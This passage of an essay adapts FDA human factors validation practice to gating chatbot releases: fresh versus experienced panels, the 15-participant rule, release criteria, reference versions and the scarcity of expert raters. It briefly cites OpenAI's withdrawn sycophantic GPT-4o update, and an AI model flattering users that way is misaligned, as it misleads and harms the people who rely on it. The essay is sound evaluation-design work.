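Medical device regulators have long experience with repeated testing as a product changes. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) distinguishes formative evaluation from validation testing. Formative evaluation helps the manufacturer find and fix problems during development. Researchers may use rough prototypes, ask participants to think aloud, and even recruit company employees. Validation testing comes at the end, with the final design and participants who represent the intended users. These participants must not be asked to think aloud, because it changes how people behave, and employees may take part only in rare cases.

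If validation reveals a design flaw and the manufacturer has done no formative evaluation, the FDA treats the test as a formative one. The manufacturer must then fix the flaw and validate the changed parts again. The consultancy Research Collective warns in *FDA and Human Factors Validation Studies* that a poor result may mean starting over with entirely new participants. An AI developer could likewise use a familiar panel to improve a chatbot and reserve a separate group and unseen test items for the release decision.

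The guidance also asks for at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, and differences in knowledge or experience can make groups distinct. The number of times each participant uses the device in the test should depend on the product. A test of a defibrillator for public places should include only one use, because a second attempt would be irrelevant in an emergency, while a device that takes practice may need several. Testing should take place an hour to several days after training, so that participants can forget as much as real users would. When a manufacturer corrects a known problem, it should also show participants the old and new designs together and ask whether the change helps.

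Fifteen people are enough to reveal common problems but not rare ones. A mistake that 10% of users make has a 79% chance of appearing at least once among 15 people. If none of them makes a mistake, the true rate could still be as high as 18%, with 95% confidence. The FDA relies on studying the cause of each error rather than a statistical pass mark. This approach works for a badly placed button, but a chatbot that gives dangerous advice once in a thousand conversations would need a much larger test.

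FDA reissued the guidance in August 2026, and according to Research Collective the testing framework did not change. A companion document sets out which changes to a device require the manufacturer to submit new validation results. Officials gave two examples in FDA's briefing on that document, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). A new touchscreen for programming an implanted pump needs a full validation study. A better algorithm for detecting growths in the bowel, with the same interface, needs only a short statement that the use of the device has not changed.

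The second rule would suit chatbots poorly because users interact mostly with the replies, so nearly every model update changes the interface. Even for the bowel device, a more accurate algorithm could lead doctors to check its results less carefully, as with the pharmacist's drug answers. A manufacturer would not see this by examining the screen layout.

### Rules for deciding on a release

A developer who tests both new and experienced participants has to decide which results can block a release. A simple rule is to require a pass in both groups. If the limit is 8% of replies flagged, the third version of the example chatbot passes with the experienced panel, which flags 6%, but fails with newcomers, who flag 10%, so the developer does not release it. With a chatbot that creates attachment over several weeks, newcomers might raise no concern while experienced participants flag more replies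 than the limit allows.

This rule does not increase the risk of a false pass, because a system that is unsafe for one group still has at most a 5% chance of passing the test with that group. It does make safe systems more likely to fail. If a safe system has a 90% chance of passing with each group, and the results are independent, it has an 81% chance of passing with both. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 25% more participants in each group.

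Developers also need a rule for when a panel's judgments are no longer reliable. Before the cycle starts, they can set a minimum share of planted errors that the panel must catch and a maximum share of harmless replies that it may flag. If the panel misses either target, the cycle is invalid and counts as neither a pass nor a failure. This prevents a tired or overly trusting panel from approving a system because it missed the system's faults. Invalid cycles should still appear in the record, since otherwise a developer could declare every unwelcome result invalid.

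Under a third rule, the developer could compare the new version with both a fixed limit and a frozen reference version. The fixed limit prevents small increases in harm from adding up to a large one. Comparing the new version with the reference reveals a sudden deterioration that is still within the limit. The developer should require evidence that the new version is no more than, say, 1 point worse than the reference.

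No one can have used a newly finished version for a month, so before release "experienced" has to mean experienced with earlier versions. The developer can then release the new version to some users, measure their reliance and attachment after four weeks, and withdraw it if these measures exceed the limits. Developers can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so they would have to run the four-week study before releasing it.

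Returning to an older version that has passed should not require a new test. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, waiting for a new panel to test the older version would have prolonged the harm.

### Cost, delay and scarce experts

These designs are expensive. Adding a fresh group of the same size doubles the number of participants in a cycle, and giving half of all participants a frozen reference version requires doubling it again to keep the same precision. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that some teams may find its 33 recommendations too demanding, but argues against adopting only some of them because a strength in one area cannot make up for a gap in another. It suggests shared templates, calculators and training to reduce the burden. For a safety gate, though, partial measures are still useful. For example,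 a developer that cannot afford to find out why a panel has changed can still detect the change with an inexpensive set of anchor items.

Delay is harder to avoid. A model that gets five major updates a year, as GPT-4o did, has about ten weeks between releases, and a four-week study would take up much of that time. Longer gates also delay updates that make a product safer. A developer can save time by keeping a rotating panel ready and reserving the full set of groups for updates that could plausibly increase a serious danger. But someone has to judge which updates those are, and they may judge wrongly, since the GPT-4o update seemed harmless to most of the people who approved it.

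A developer may run out of suitable participants before it runs out of money. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants, and they needed 46 technical specialists, about a dozen per type of weapon, to score the plans. If 60 qualified virologists are willing to help and each cycle uses 15 new ones, the pool lasts four cycles. When experts are this scarce, the developer has to let them return, use anchor items to measure how they have changed, and save a few newcomers for the most important decisions.

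Gupta and colleagues also suggest having AI systems score the plans first and experts check the scores. This would save the experts time, but they may come to accept the AI's scores too readily, so they should still judge some plans without seeing a score.
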